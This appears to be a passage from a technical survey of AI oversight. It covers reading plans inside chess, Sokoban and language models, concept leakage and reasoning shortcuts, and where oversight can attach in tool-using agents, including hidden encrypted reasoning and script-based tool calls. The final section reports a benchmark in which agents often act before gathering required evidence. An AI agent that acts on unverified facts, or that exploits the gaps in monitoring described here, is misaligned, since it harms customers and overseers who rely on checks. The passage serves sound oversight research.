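*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting both players' moves. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Patching a later move's square had the strongest effect when the opponent had just captured on the square where the player's previous move ended, as on g6. The same attention head also carried information back from the fifth move. Evidence for the seventh move was weak, with a probe performing only slightly better than one on a random network.

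To test whether Leela considers alternative lines, Cruz needed puzzles in which it was divided between two first moves and fairly sure how each line would continue. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. But Cruz says the tests cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

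### Moves that the network finds and does not play

An overseer who reads a plan inside a network will want to know whether the network acts on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations of each Leela layer directly to the output stage, which gives the move the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and, using nearly the same criteria, 23,601 solved ones. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

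Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still present and influenced the output. However, the last layers increasingly favour safe moves, and the correct move in these puzzles is usually a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

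External search corrects most of these errors. The search that produces Leela's training data gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Even a single step of search might reveal the problem, because in 97% of the forgotten puzzles the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A program could try each candidate move, compare the resulting values and flag any disagreement with the network's choice, although somebody would have to test how often this raises false alarms in ordinary positions.

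In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to explain such errors in more detail. They break down a newer Leela network's computation into features, which are directions in its activations that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as an enemy knight. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that overweighted the defensive role of another pawn.

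Lin and colleagues checked their labels for selected features by writing a rule for each one and comparing it with the feature's activity. For simple features, such as the one for an enemy knight, the rule and the activity matched perfectly. Another feature seemed to stand for capturing a pawn while giving check or winning the queen. The rule held in 74% of the cases where this feature was active, but the feature was active in only 7.7% of the cases the rule covers. The label may help to explain a particular decision, but an alarm based on the feature alone would miss most of the situations the label describes.

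### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have described the internal planning of a much smaller network in far more detail. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of 1.29 million parameters to play it. The network learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels, each a 10×10 grid with four boxes. It had no search program or description of the rules.

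The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. Its three layers run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers corresponding to the squares of the level.

A probe on this state could predict the direction of box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. The agent also sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box, while its plan improves. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. An observer who saw only the moves might mistake the circling for a malfunction.

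Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then showed that much of the plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as path channels. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes to the right, a high number on a square means a box there will at some point be pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

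They also changed the activations to redirect the agent, and compared the results with changes made through the earlier probes.

| What the researchers changed | Attempts that redirected the agent |
|---|---|
| Agent movement, through a probe | 20.7% |
| Agent movement, in its channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Box movement, in its channels | 86.3% |
| Channels that hold only the next action | 99.7% |

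The probes did worse partly because they also drew on channels that only correlate with the plan. The last row is the least informative for oversight because its channels feed almost directly into the output, so changing them is much like overriding the move.

The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an empty corridor and its target is square 6. The network first marks "push right" on square 1 and on square 5, next to the target. One kernel extends the plan forwards to square 2, and another extends it backwards to square 4. After one more step, the two halves meet on square 3. Weaker kernels add turns, so the plan continues straight where it can.

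Walls produce negative numbers, which the same kernels carry back along the path until that part of the plan disappears and another route can replace it. When the researchers forced the numbers at one wall to be positive, the plan went straight through that wall. If two routes compete, the activations for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger route remains.

This knowledge let the researchers repair a failure. After they replaced the final stage, which accepts only 10×10 levels, the network could solve zigzag levels of up to 15×15, but on larger ones the plan faded before it reached its goal. Multiplying the weights that maintain the internal state by 1.2 extended the limit to 25×25. The network also solved a 40×40 version of a level with a dead end, which it had previously solved only at 20×20. The paper is inconsistent about the factor used in this last case.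 Its main text gives 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and says that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop as the network's activations became chaotic, which suggests that the useful range is narrow.

Another experiment showed that the network favours the plan that connects first and most strongly, which is usually but not always the shortest. The agent appears to be minimising distance, because training penalised every step and it usually takes the shortest route. The researchers gave it a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and filled in both plans until each was two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When the longer plan was missing three squares and the shorter plan two, it chose the shorter route.

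### What these readings require

Printing AlphaZero's search tree requires no knowledge of chess strategy. To find look-ahead in Leela, Jenner and colleagues first had to guess that the network stores a future move on the squares involved in it. They also had to choose which future move to look for, which puzzles to include, how to corrupt each position and what form the probe should take. If the network stored some plans in another way, these tests could miss them.

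Inspecting these networks takes little computing. Jenner and colleagues needed about a day on a fast graphics processor for all their experiments, and Cruz needed two days on a consumer graphics card. Most of the effort is expert labour, and the resulting description is incomplete. In the Sokoban network, 21 channels still have no label, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

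Failing to find a structure in a network is also weak evidence that it does not exist. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the Sokoban network holds several plans at once or has a mechanism for choosing between them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not perform explicit search. A year later, the same group found two competing routes active at once and the connections through which one suppresses the other. By contrast, when a search tree is stored, an overseer can be sure that the search did not examine a move with no visits.

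Retraining creates further work, because a new network may store the same information in different places. The Sokoban results are fairly encouraging, because four more networks trained from different random weights developed similar channels and kernels, and an automatic method found many of the relevant channels. In the main network, the competition between directions emerged within the first 1% of training and kept its form afterwards. But all five networks share a design that gives each channel a map of the level, which language models lack.

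### Plans in language models

Researchers looking for plans in a language model must first decide what counts as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the task requires no planning. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later and to choose earlier words that fit.

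They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, while the two smallest always chose "a". The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was the more common "a", which suggests that the models use the planned word mainly to override that default.

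This is planning one word ahead. The larger Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance when writing couplets, but seldom used it to shape the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words before it.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures, without probes, how much information a model's internal states contain about text it has yet to write. The states contain information about later words when the task requires it, and about answers the model does not give. This is similar to Cruz's evidence of alternative moves, but it shows only that the information is present. To block a rejected answer from returning, an overseer would still need to know which activations to change.

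Those activations are in different places in different models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used activation patching to find where information about a planned word influences the output. Of the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B showed this influence at the line break, and it moved there from the last word of the preceding line around layer 30. A monitor that read only the line break would therefore miss the plan in the other models and in Gemma's earlier layers.

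## Does a symbol still mean what its name says after joint training?

Designers can choose meanings first and train a network to report them, rather than probe a finished network for meanings that nobody assigned. In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns an input into scores for a list of named concepts, and a second network computes the answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this older idea its current name and form. In one of the paper's models, the first network examines an X-ray of a knee and scores ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second uses the ten scores to grade the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who recognises a supposed bone spur as a flaw in the image can change that score, and the second network computes a new grade.

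This is a short pipeline with a typed interface. Its builders can keep the order of the steps and the list of names fixed and vary only whether learning signals cross the interface. Few other systems come as close to a controlled experiment on coupling in training. The question is whether the names keep their meanings, as it was with the refund form, where training on outcomes could turn "damage reported" into a label for customers likely to complain.

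### One interface, three training schemes

Let x be the input, c the true concept values from human annotators, and y the correct answer. The first network, g, maps x to concept scores, and the second, f, maps the scores to an answer. L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer, both added up over all training examples. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes:

- Independent training: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y).
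- Sequential training: g minimises L_C(g(x), c) and then stays fixed, while f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training: f and g together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

Under independent training, f is trained on the true concept values but receives g's imperfect scores when the model is in use. Sequential training lets f adapt to g's mistakes, but only joint training lets an error in the answer change how g scores the concepts. The weight given to the concept labels is set by λ. At λ = 0 the labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary network. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, summarise the usual view that joint training often gives the best answers but lets concepts drift from their intended meanings, independent training keeps the meanings closest to the labels, and sequential training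 is a compromise.

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on 36,369 knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For the birds, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee columns give root mean square errors, and lower is better in every column.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified | Error in knee concepts | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
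| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, concepts read by a probe | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

Naming the concepts in advance gave much more accurate readings than probing for them afterwards. Joint training also looks favorable on the bird task, where it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck and its concept scores were about as accurate as those of the other schemes.

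### What else a concept score can carry

A model that grades a knee from its score for one concept should not do much better than a predictor given that concept's true value. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training models with a single knee concept at a time. Depending on the concept, the predictor given the true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. Independent training (0.58 to 0.79) and sequential training (0.56 to 0.76) came close to that range, but joint training gave lower errors of 0.44 to 0.50. The best jointly trained single-concept model came close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Its one score must have carried a good deal of information about the grade that had nothing to do with the concept, which researchers call leakage.

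Leakage is possible because a score is a continuous number, while most concepts take only a few values. Suppose any score above 0.5 counts as "bone spur present". A jointly trained network can give spurs a score of 0.6 in mild cases and 0.9 in severe ones. Both scores count as correct, so its concept accuracy can be perfect even though the second network can recover the severity from the score.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each concept to be recoverable from its score but does not stop the score from carrying other information. In one test, a model named the shape of an object in artificial images with 100% accuracy, using concepts that carry little information about shape. When they added a penalty on information that the concept labels do not explain,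 accuracy fell to 30.1%. The concept scores were fully accurate in both cases, so an overseer who tracked only concept accuracy would have seen no difference. On bird photographs, where the concepts are more informative, the same penalty lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%.

Coupling in form matters here as well as coupling in training. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report results for soft scores, which keep their decimals, and for hard ones, which are a plain yes or no. These are the shares of birds that each model identified correctly:

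| Training | Soft scores | Hard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Independent | 63.9% | 64.4% |

On the birds, joint training added seven points when the scores had decimals and less than one when they did not, which suggests that most of its advantage came from leakage. The pattern was much weaker on a set of animal photographs, where the gains were 2.4 points with decimals and 1.7 without. Leakage can also occur with hard scores. A jointly trained network can still mark a doubtful bone spur as present because the knee looks bad in other ways, and the "damage reported" field would go wrong in the same way.

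Galliamov and colleagues also penalize the information that passes from the image into the concepts. In the soft joint model, this penalty reduced one measure of leakage from 4.69 to about 2 and raised accuracy to 72.7%. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty, which reduced accuracy, is stricter. Galliamov and colleagues still reward concept scores for predicting the answer, so their models can keep useful information that the stricter penalty would remove.

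Even independent training leaves some doubt about what a score stands for. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the "wing pattern" score and found that pixels across the whole bird did, under both joint and independent training. They caution that their mapping methods may not suit such models. But the training labels are a plausible cause, because Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy annotations by giving every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore score the wing pattern correctly by recognising the species from its beak.

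### Correcting a concept

Correcting a concept's score directly tests whether the answer depends on that concept. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing wrong scores with the true values, and accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. The result depends on the bottleneck, which lets the second network see only the concepts. If a network predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same image, changing a concept has no effect on the answer. If the second network receives the image as well as the concepts, a correction has some effect, but the network may still infer the old value from the image.

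Leakage makes the effect of a correction harder to predict. Soft models often pass on raw scores with no upper limit, so no single number means "present". According to Almudévar and colleagues, the convention is to use the 95th percentile of the scores seen in the data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". In the bone spur example, high scores had come to indicate severe arthritis. A radiologist who marks a missed spur as present in a mild case would therefore also give the second network a score that indicates severe arthritis.

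Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the error of ordinary concept bottleneck models. In Galliamov and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of soft joint models dipped partway through a series of corrections. But in Almudévar and colleagues' tests on animal photographs, where every model retained little extra information, corrections helped all the models about equally.

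Unfamiliar inputs cause a different failure. Several newer designs give each concept a vector, so that extra information survives when somebody corrects the concept. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) corrected every concept in such a model on bird photographs with added noise. The model was still much less accurate than on clean photographs, because the vectors had preserved leaked information that the noise had made misleading. A plain concept bottleneck model was equally accurate on both after correction, because the corrections had overwritten everything that came from the noisy image.

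Their remedy, MixCEM, multiplies the leaked part of each concept by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H(p) is the entropy of that prediction, a measure of uncertainty between 0 and 1. At a probability of 95%, the factor is about 0.71, so most of the leaked information gets through. At 60%, it is about 0.03. This works to the extent that the network's predictions are uncertain on unfamiliar images. If it confidently scores a concept wrong, the leaked information still reaches the answer.

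### The case for keeping some leakage

In most of these results, leakage counts as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concepts identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about equally well. Requiring a model without leakage may therefore produce one that bases every answer on named concepts but is wrong more than half the time.

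Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means the extra numbers hold all the information in the image about the answer that the concepts miss. Localisation means the information about each concept stays in the part that an overseer edits. To encourage both, training adds a loss for the error in the answer after every concept has been set to its true value. This loss lengthened training by about 10% in one case, and even very leaky models trained with it improved when somebody corrected their concepts.

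The named concepts also kept their roles. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the greatest weight for each species. On average, the leaky model and the independently trained one shared 4.3 of the five. Two runs of the independently trained model shared 4.5, so the leaky model differed from it only slightly more than a second run would. Without the additional loss, the overlap was only 2.0. This evidence supports only the limited claim that leakage need not displace the concepts if training includes corrections.

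Later the same year, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) showed that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. It proves that a correct edit can increase the error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding exactly. This happens because the second network learns to use a concept score in combination with the extra information, and an edit changes only the score.

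Suppose, for example, that a bone spur should add 1 to the arthritis grade, and the first network tends to miss spurs in blurred X-rays. The second network can learn to compensate by adding 0.8 whenever the unnamed numbers indicate blur. When the first network misses a spur in a blurred X-ray, the grade is then only 0.2 too low. But if a radiologist correctly marks the spur as present, the second network adds 1 for the spur and still adds 0.8 for the blur, which makes the grade 0.8 too high.

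Verghese and colleagues measured such harm on the bird photographs by correcting sets of 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that raises the error reduced this share to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, although the concept scores were slightly less accurate than in models trained without the additional loss or the penalty.

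The harm behind the 91.2% figure was small on average. The worst point along the way raised the average loss by only 0.0054, and the new penalty cut this rise to 0.0004. Correcting all 50 concepts in a model with neither loss raised the average loss by 0.0198. But an overseer edits one case at a time, and these averages over many photographs don't show how much harm a correct edit can do in a single case.

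Few overseers would check 50 concepts. A radiologist is more likely to correct only the one she is sure about, a case that training on full corrections does not cover. Before a hospital lets her rely on such edits, its engineers should measure what happens after one, two or three corrections on cases with known answers. In a leaky model, an unchanged grade may mean either that the concept she corrected was irrelevant or that the extra information outweighed it.

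Hard scores and written rules are safer where an edit must have a predictable effect. In the refund pipeline, the rules receive a yes or no for "damage reported", so changing that field has the same effect for every customer whose other fields are the same. Leakage could still influence how the extraction model fills in the field, but not what the rules do with a correction.

### How a name can come to mean something else

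Annotators labelled every concept in the models above, which takes a lot of work. Many systems that combine networks with rules do without such labels. In these systems, written rules replace the second network, and the first network learns its concepts only from whether the rules reach the right conclusion. A concept may then come to mean something entirely different from what its name says. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut, and illustrates it with a self-driving car.

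The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network reports which of the two are present but is trained only on the correct decision, stop or go. Suppose the network learns the two names the wrong way round, and engineers later reuse it in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

| What is there | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
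|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops, correctly | Drives at the pedestrian |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops, correctly | Stops for no reason |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |

The ordinary car makes no mistakes, so no test of its driving decisions can reveal the swap. But its explanations are already wrong, because it gives a red light as the reason when it stops for a pedestrian. Formal verification would not reveal the swap either. An engineer could validly prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be about stopping for red lights, because that is what the symbol now means.

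In Marconato and colleagues' version, the network reports a red light for both red lights and pedestrians, instead of swapping the two names. The emergency vehicle then handles real red lights correctly and fails only when it meets a pedestrian. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler case, in which a network receives three images of digits and the only rule is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy the rule every time by reading every image as 0. They count shared meaning between neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required.

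### Symmetries in the rules

The truth value of "pedestrian or red light" stays the same if the two names are swapped. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, identify such symmetries as the source of reasoning shortcuts. They consider every assignment of names to a network's outputs that satisfies all the rules. If the intended assignment is the only one, the rules permit no shortcut. Otherwise, training on the rules alone provides no way to distinguish it from the others.

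In their introductory example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. One rule requires the first and fourth to add up to 3, and another requires the same of the second and third. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, and only one of them is intended. Telling the network that the second output stands for 1 also settles the third, and leaves two assignments. (The paper gives four, which is the count if two outputs may share a digit.)

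One check for shortcuts is to swap each pair of names and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that rules without shortcuts must break under every swap, but that this is not enough to rule shortcuts out. Some rules, such as those based on remainders after division, break under every swap but still hold when three or more names rotate.

A complete check for shortcuts is hard in general. A program can quickly verify one alternative assignment that shows a shortcut exists, but to show that there is none, it has to rule out every alternative. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether there are no shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in its size, and that finding one would prove P = NP. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Finding the smallest set of extra rules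 that removes them all is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, and many practical sets of rules are small. Takemura and colleagues provide a program that lists the alternative assignments and another that adds rules until only the intended one remains, though it may add more than necessary. They ran their methods on eight benchmark problems. The check applies to the rules, so engineers can run it before training. It shows whether a shortcut is possible, but only tests on the network can show whether it has learned one.

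### What it costs to fix the meaning

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the favourable case in Takemura and colleagues' analysis, each answer about what an output stands for rules out half of the remaining assignments, so ten answers are enough to find the right one among a thousand. In the worst case, somebody has to label every output whose meaning is in doubt. Marra and colleagues point out that needing labels removes one of the main attractions of learning from rules, which is that it works without them. Pretrained vision and language models can supply labels with little human effort, but the labels may reproduce those models' errors about the concepts.

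Training on a second task can rule out some of the same errors as concept labels. Suppose the car's network can treat each of the four kinds of scene separately. The ordinary stopping rule then allows 27 ways of reporting them. The network has to report a clear road as "neither", because only that report leads to "go", but for each of the other three scenes it can give any of the three reports that lead to "stop". Labelling the scenes that contain only a pedestrian would leave nine ways. Training on the emergency vehicle's decisions as well, without any concept labels, leaves four. The network now has to report a red light without a pedestrian correctly, because only then does the ordinary car stop while the emergency vehicle goes. It also has to report every pedestrian. It may still get the light wrong when a pedestrian is present, because neither rule depends on the light in that case.

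The engineers would have to think of the emergency rule in advance and collect examples of it, including the rare ones. They could also limit which functions the network can learn. If the network must give each kind of object its own name, only the intended naming and the full swap remain, and one labelled photograph is enough to tell them apart. Marconato and colleagues describe many other strategies, but they consider it an open problem to find an effective one that doesn't need a lot of annotation.

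Uncertainty estimates serve the more modest goal of warning the overseer that a name is unreliable. One approach is to train several networks on the same task. If some have learned "pedestrian" and others "red light" for the same scenes, their disagreement exposes the ambiguity, but this requires training and running all of them. A single network often cannot represent this ambiguity, because many systems store a separate probability for each concept and treat the concepts as independent. In a scene with only a pedestrian, representing uncertainty between the two names would mean giving each a probability of 50%. If the two are independent, that implies a 25% chance of "neither", which leads to "go". Training penalises this, so it pushes the network towards certainty about one name without evidence favouring it over the other. Designs that represent combinations of concepts avoid the problem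 but usually need more computation.

Other uncertainty estimates detect unusual inputs but are little help in checking whether concepts still match their names. Zhang and colleagues learn a template for each class, which lists the concepts that should be present, and measure how far an image's concept scores are from it. If an image is too far from every template, the model gives no answer, and a person can take over. But if the network had swapped two concepts' names, the templates would contain the same swap, so the scores would still match them well.

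Testing for a suspected swap takes far fewer labels than preventing every possible one. A small set of photographs with pedestrians at green lights would expose the car's error, as long as someone checked the network's reports against the photographs and not just the car's decisions. They would have to repeat this check after each round of retraining on the car's decisions, because that training doesn't ensure that symbols keep the meanings their names suggest.

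## Where can oversight attach in a tool-using language agent?

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, a tool-using language agent has no list of named concepts between its input and its decision. To pay a refund, however, it must write a request, and the host program (the ordinary software that a shop runs around the model) determines whether to carry it out. Each request is therefore a typed interface in a loop that otherwise runs mostly on free text.

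### One turn of the loop

Suppose the shop runs its refund assistant on a current Claude model from Anthropic, and the owner of the cracked coffee machine writes in. One turn then goes like this:

1. The host program sends the model the shop's policy, the customer's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that declares its arguments.
2. The model writes reasoning about what to do.
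3. The model requests the order-lookup tool, gives the order number as the argument, and stops.
4. The host program looks up the order and sends back the result, along with everything the model has written so far.
5. The model reasons about the result, then requests another tool or writes its answer.

In CoALA's terms, the reasoning is an internal action and the refund an external one.

Reasoning between tool calls is a fairly recent feature, and Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares a task with and without it. A user asks how the revenue from 150 units at 50 dollars each compares with the monthly average, and the model calls a calculator and then queries a database. Without the feature, the model reasons only once, at the start, and adds no explanation before the database query. With it, the model writes a new passage after the calculator returns 7,500 and another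 after the database returns an average of 5,200. An overseer who could read these passages would have an explanation alongside every action, written after the model had seen the latest result.

| What passes | Form | What the shop sees | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Text | A summary at most | Limit the length of the whole response |
| Tool request | A named tool with declared arguments | All of it | Refuse it, hold it, or run it with other arguments |
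| Tool result | Text or structured data | All of it | Correct it before sending it back |
| Answer to the customer | Text | All of it | Edit or block it before the customer reads it |

### Reasoning that the customer cannot read

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Newer models return an empty field by default, but the shop can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Either way, the host program receives the full reasoning in encrypted form. It has to send this back unchanged with the tool result, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so the model can continue where it stopped.

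A summary can help staff follow what the agent is doing, but it fails the causality test because the model that does the reasoning never receives it. If the summary shows that the model has confused two orders, correcting the summary has no effect. The server also ignores anything someone writes into an empty reasoning field. The shop cannot tell whether the summary omits an important sentence, because it does not have the original reasoning to compare it with.

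The rest of the conversation has also become harder to edit. On seven recent models, Anthropic checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed. If the host program alters the instructions, the tool list or an earlier message, every later block of reasoning fails the check, and the server may reject the request. Van Clief and McDermott's folders, by contrast, allow such edits. The shop can still correct a tool result before sending it to the model. It can also add a message with the right figure later, but the old figure stays in the conversation, and the model has to use the new one instead.

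*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls that AI companies offer, reports that OpenAI similarly gives its customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Only the company that runs the model can therefore attach oversight to the full text. A shop that wants to read all of a model's reasoning can run an open-weight model on its own computers, which also gives it access to the model's activations.

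Several of Anthropic's newer models can write a short progress update just before a tool call, saying what they have found and what they are about to do. These updates are for the person watching, and a shop can display them while the reasoning stays hidden. They are a poor substitute for a record, though, because the model may skip any of them, it writes fewer in long chains of calls, and the shop receives only a summary of each one.

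### Twenty employees and one script

Anthropic also offers an arrangement with far fewer turns, described in *Programmatic tool calling*. The model writes a Python script that calls the tools as functions, and the script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a server. When the script calls one of the customer's tools, it pauses, and the host program receives the request as usual. The result goes back to the script, and the model receives only the script's final output.

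The documentation's example is a company that wants to know which of 20 employees have exceeded their expense budgets. With direct calls, the model needs 20 round trips and must read thousands of expense items. With a script, a short loop fetches each employee's items, adds them up, compares the total with the limit and prints the names of those over it. The model then has to read only a few lines instead of hundreds of kilobytes.

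The script reaches the company together with the first paused request. An overseer can therefore read the whole plan before any of the company's tools has run, although the script has already started in the sandbox. Suppose the script compares every employee's total with 5,000 dollars, but senior staff have a limit of 8,000. The overseer can see this mistake in a single line, which applies to every employee. If the model worked through a loop of 20 calls instead, the mistake might be hidden in its reasoning and affect only some employees. An auditor can also rerun the script on the logged results and get the same list of names, whereas a second run of the model might produce a different list. The model writes the script, but ordinary code holds the control logic while the script runs.

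The drawback is that the model doesn't reason between calls while the script runs. Suppose one employee has spent 5,600 dollars against a limit of 5,000, but 900 of that was a conference fee with a note recording a manager's approval. A model reading the items one by one might notice the note and leave the employee off the list. The script adds the amounts and prints the name, so the note never reaches the model. A narrow handover loses information in this way, but here the company can easily recover the note because its own program supplied the data.

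| | 20 direct calls | One script |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Every expense item | The names that the script prints |
| Where the rule is | In the model's reasoning | In the code |
| Reasoning between calls | Yes | No |
| What the host program receives | Every request | Every request, and the script |
| Time to answer a request | No fixed limit | About 4 minutes |

The host program still receives each call, so a limit in a tool's own code works equally well in both arrangements. Each request also carries a label identifying the script it came from, so a company can accept lookups from scripts but refuse payments from them. There is also a setting for which tools a script may call, but the documentation describes it as guiding the model, so it would be prudent for the host program to check the label too.

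Human approval works less well for calls made from a script. If the host program does not answer within about four minutes, the script receives a timeout error, and the model typically tries the call again. A direct call can wait over a weekend for a manager's approval, since nothing is running in the meantime. The host program also cannot attach a comment to the results it sends to a script. If it refuses a request, the error goes to the code, which may skip that employee and continue. The option that makes a model's tool arguments conform strictly to their schema does not work with scripts, so the host program has to validate the arguments itself.

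Whether a script saves money depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, scripts reduced billed input by about 38% without changing accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark, where each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, they raised costs by about 8% without changing the scores. The refund assistant resembles the second benchmark, because its next step usually depends on how it interprets the last result. Developers therefore have a financial reason to use scripts for bulk work under a fixed rule, which is also where a readable rule is most useful to an overseer.

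Keeping results away from the model can help protect personal data. In a blog post on the same technique, Anthropic describes host software that replaces names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them, then restores them when the data moves to another tool. Fixed rules can also govern where data may go. However, somebody has to maintain a secure sandbox for model-written code, with resource limits and monitoring.

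### Acting before the evidence is in

With or without scripts, a check on each request can confirm that a refund is below 500 dollars, but the request alone isn't enough to confirm that the agent has found out what it needed to know. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents act without the necessary evidence. Their benchmark has 656 simulated cases in six areas, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the model only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it has to investigate with tools and then decide whether to act.

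For every action, the benchmark specifies which facts the agent must establish first. A program replays the run and checks that the agent obtained each fact about the right object before acting. If the task is to refund charge C2, for example, reading the amount of charge C1 does not count, even if both are for $49.99. An agent that refunds the correct charge by the correct amount without first looking it up also fails. The check uses only the task, the tool calls and their results, not the model's reasoning.

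Lin and colleagues ran five models, each inside two different host programs, and repeated every case three times.

| Measure | Range over the ten combinations |
|---|---|
| Correct judgements of a proposed action | 78% to 98% |
| Full success on cases that need one action | 31% to 61% |
| Acted before the evidence was complete, among runs with an action | 37% to 67% |
| Correct action once the evidence was complete | 83% to 100% |
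| Stopped too early when the right outcome was to investigate and do nothing | 22% to 63% |

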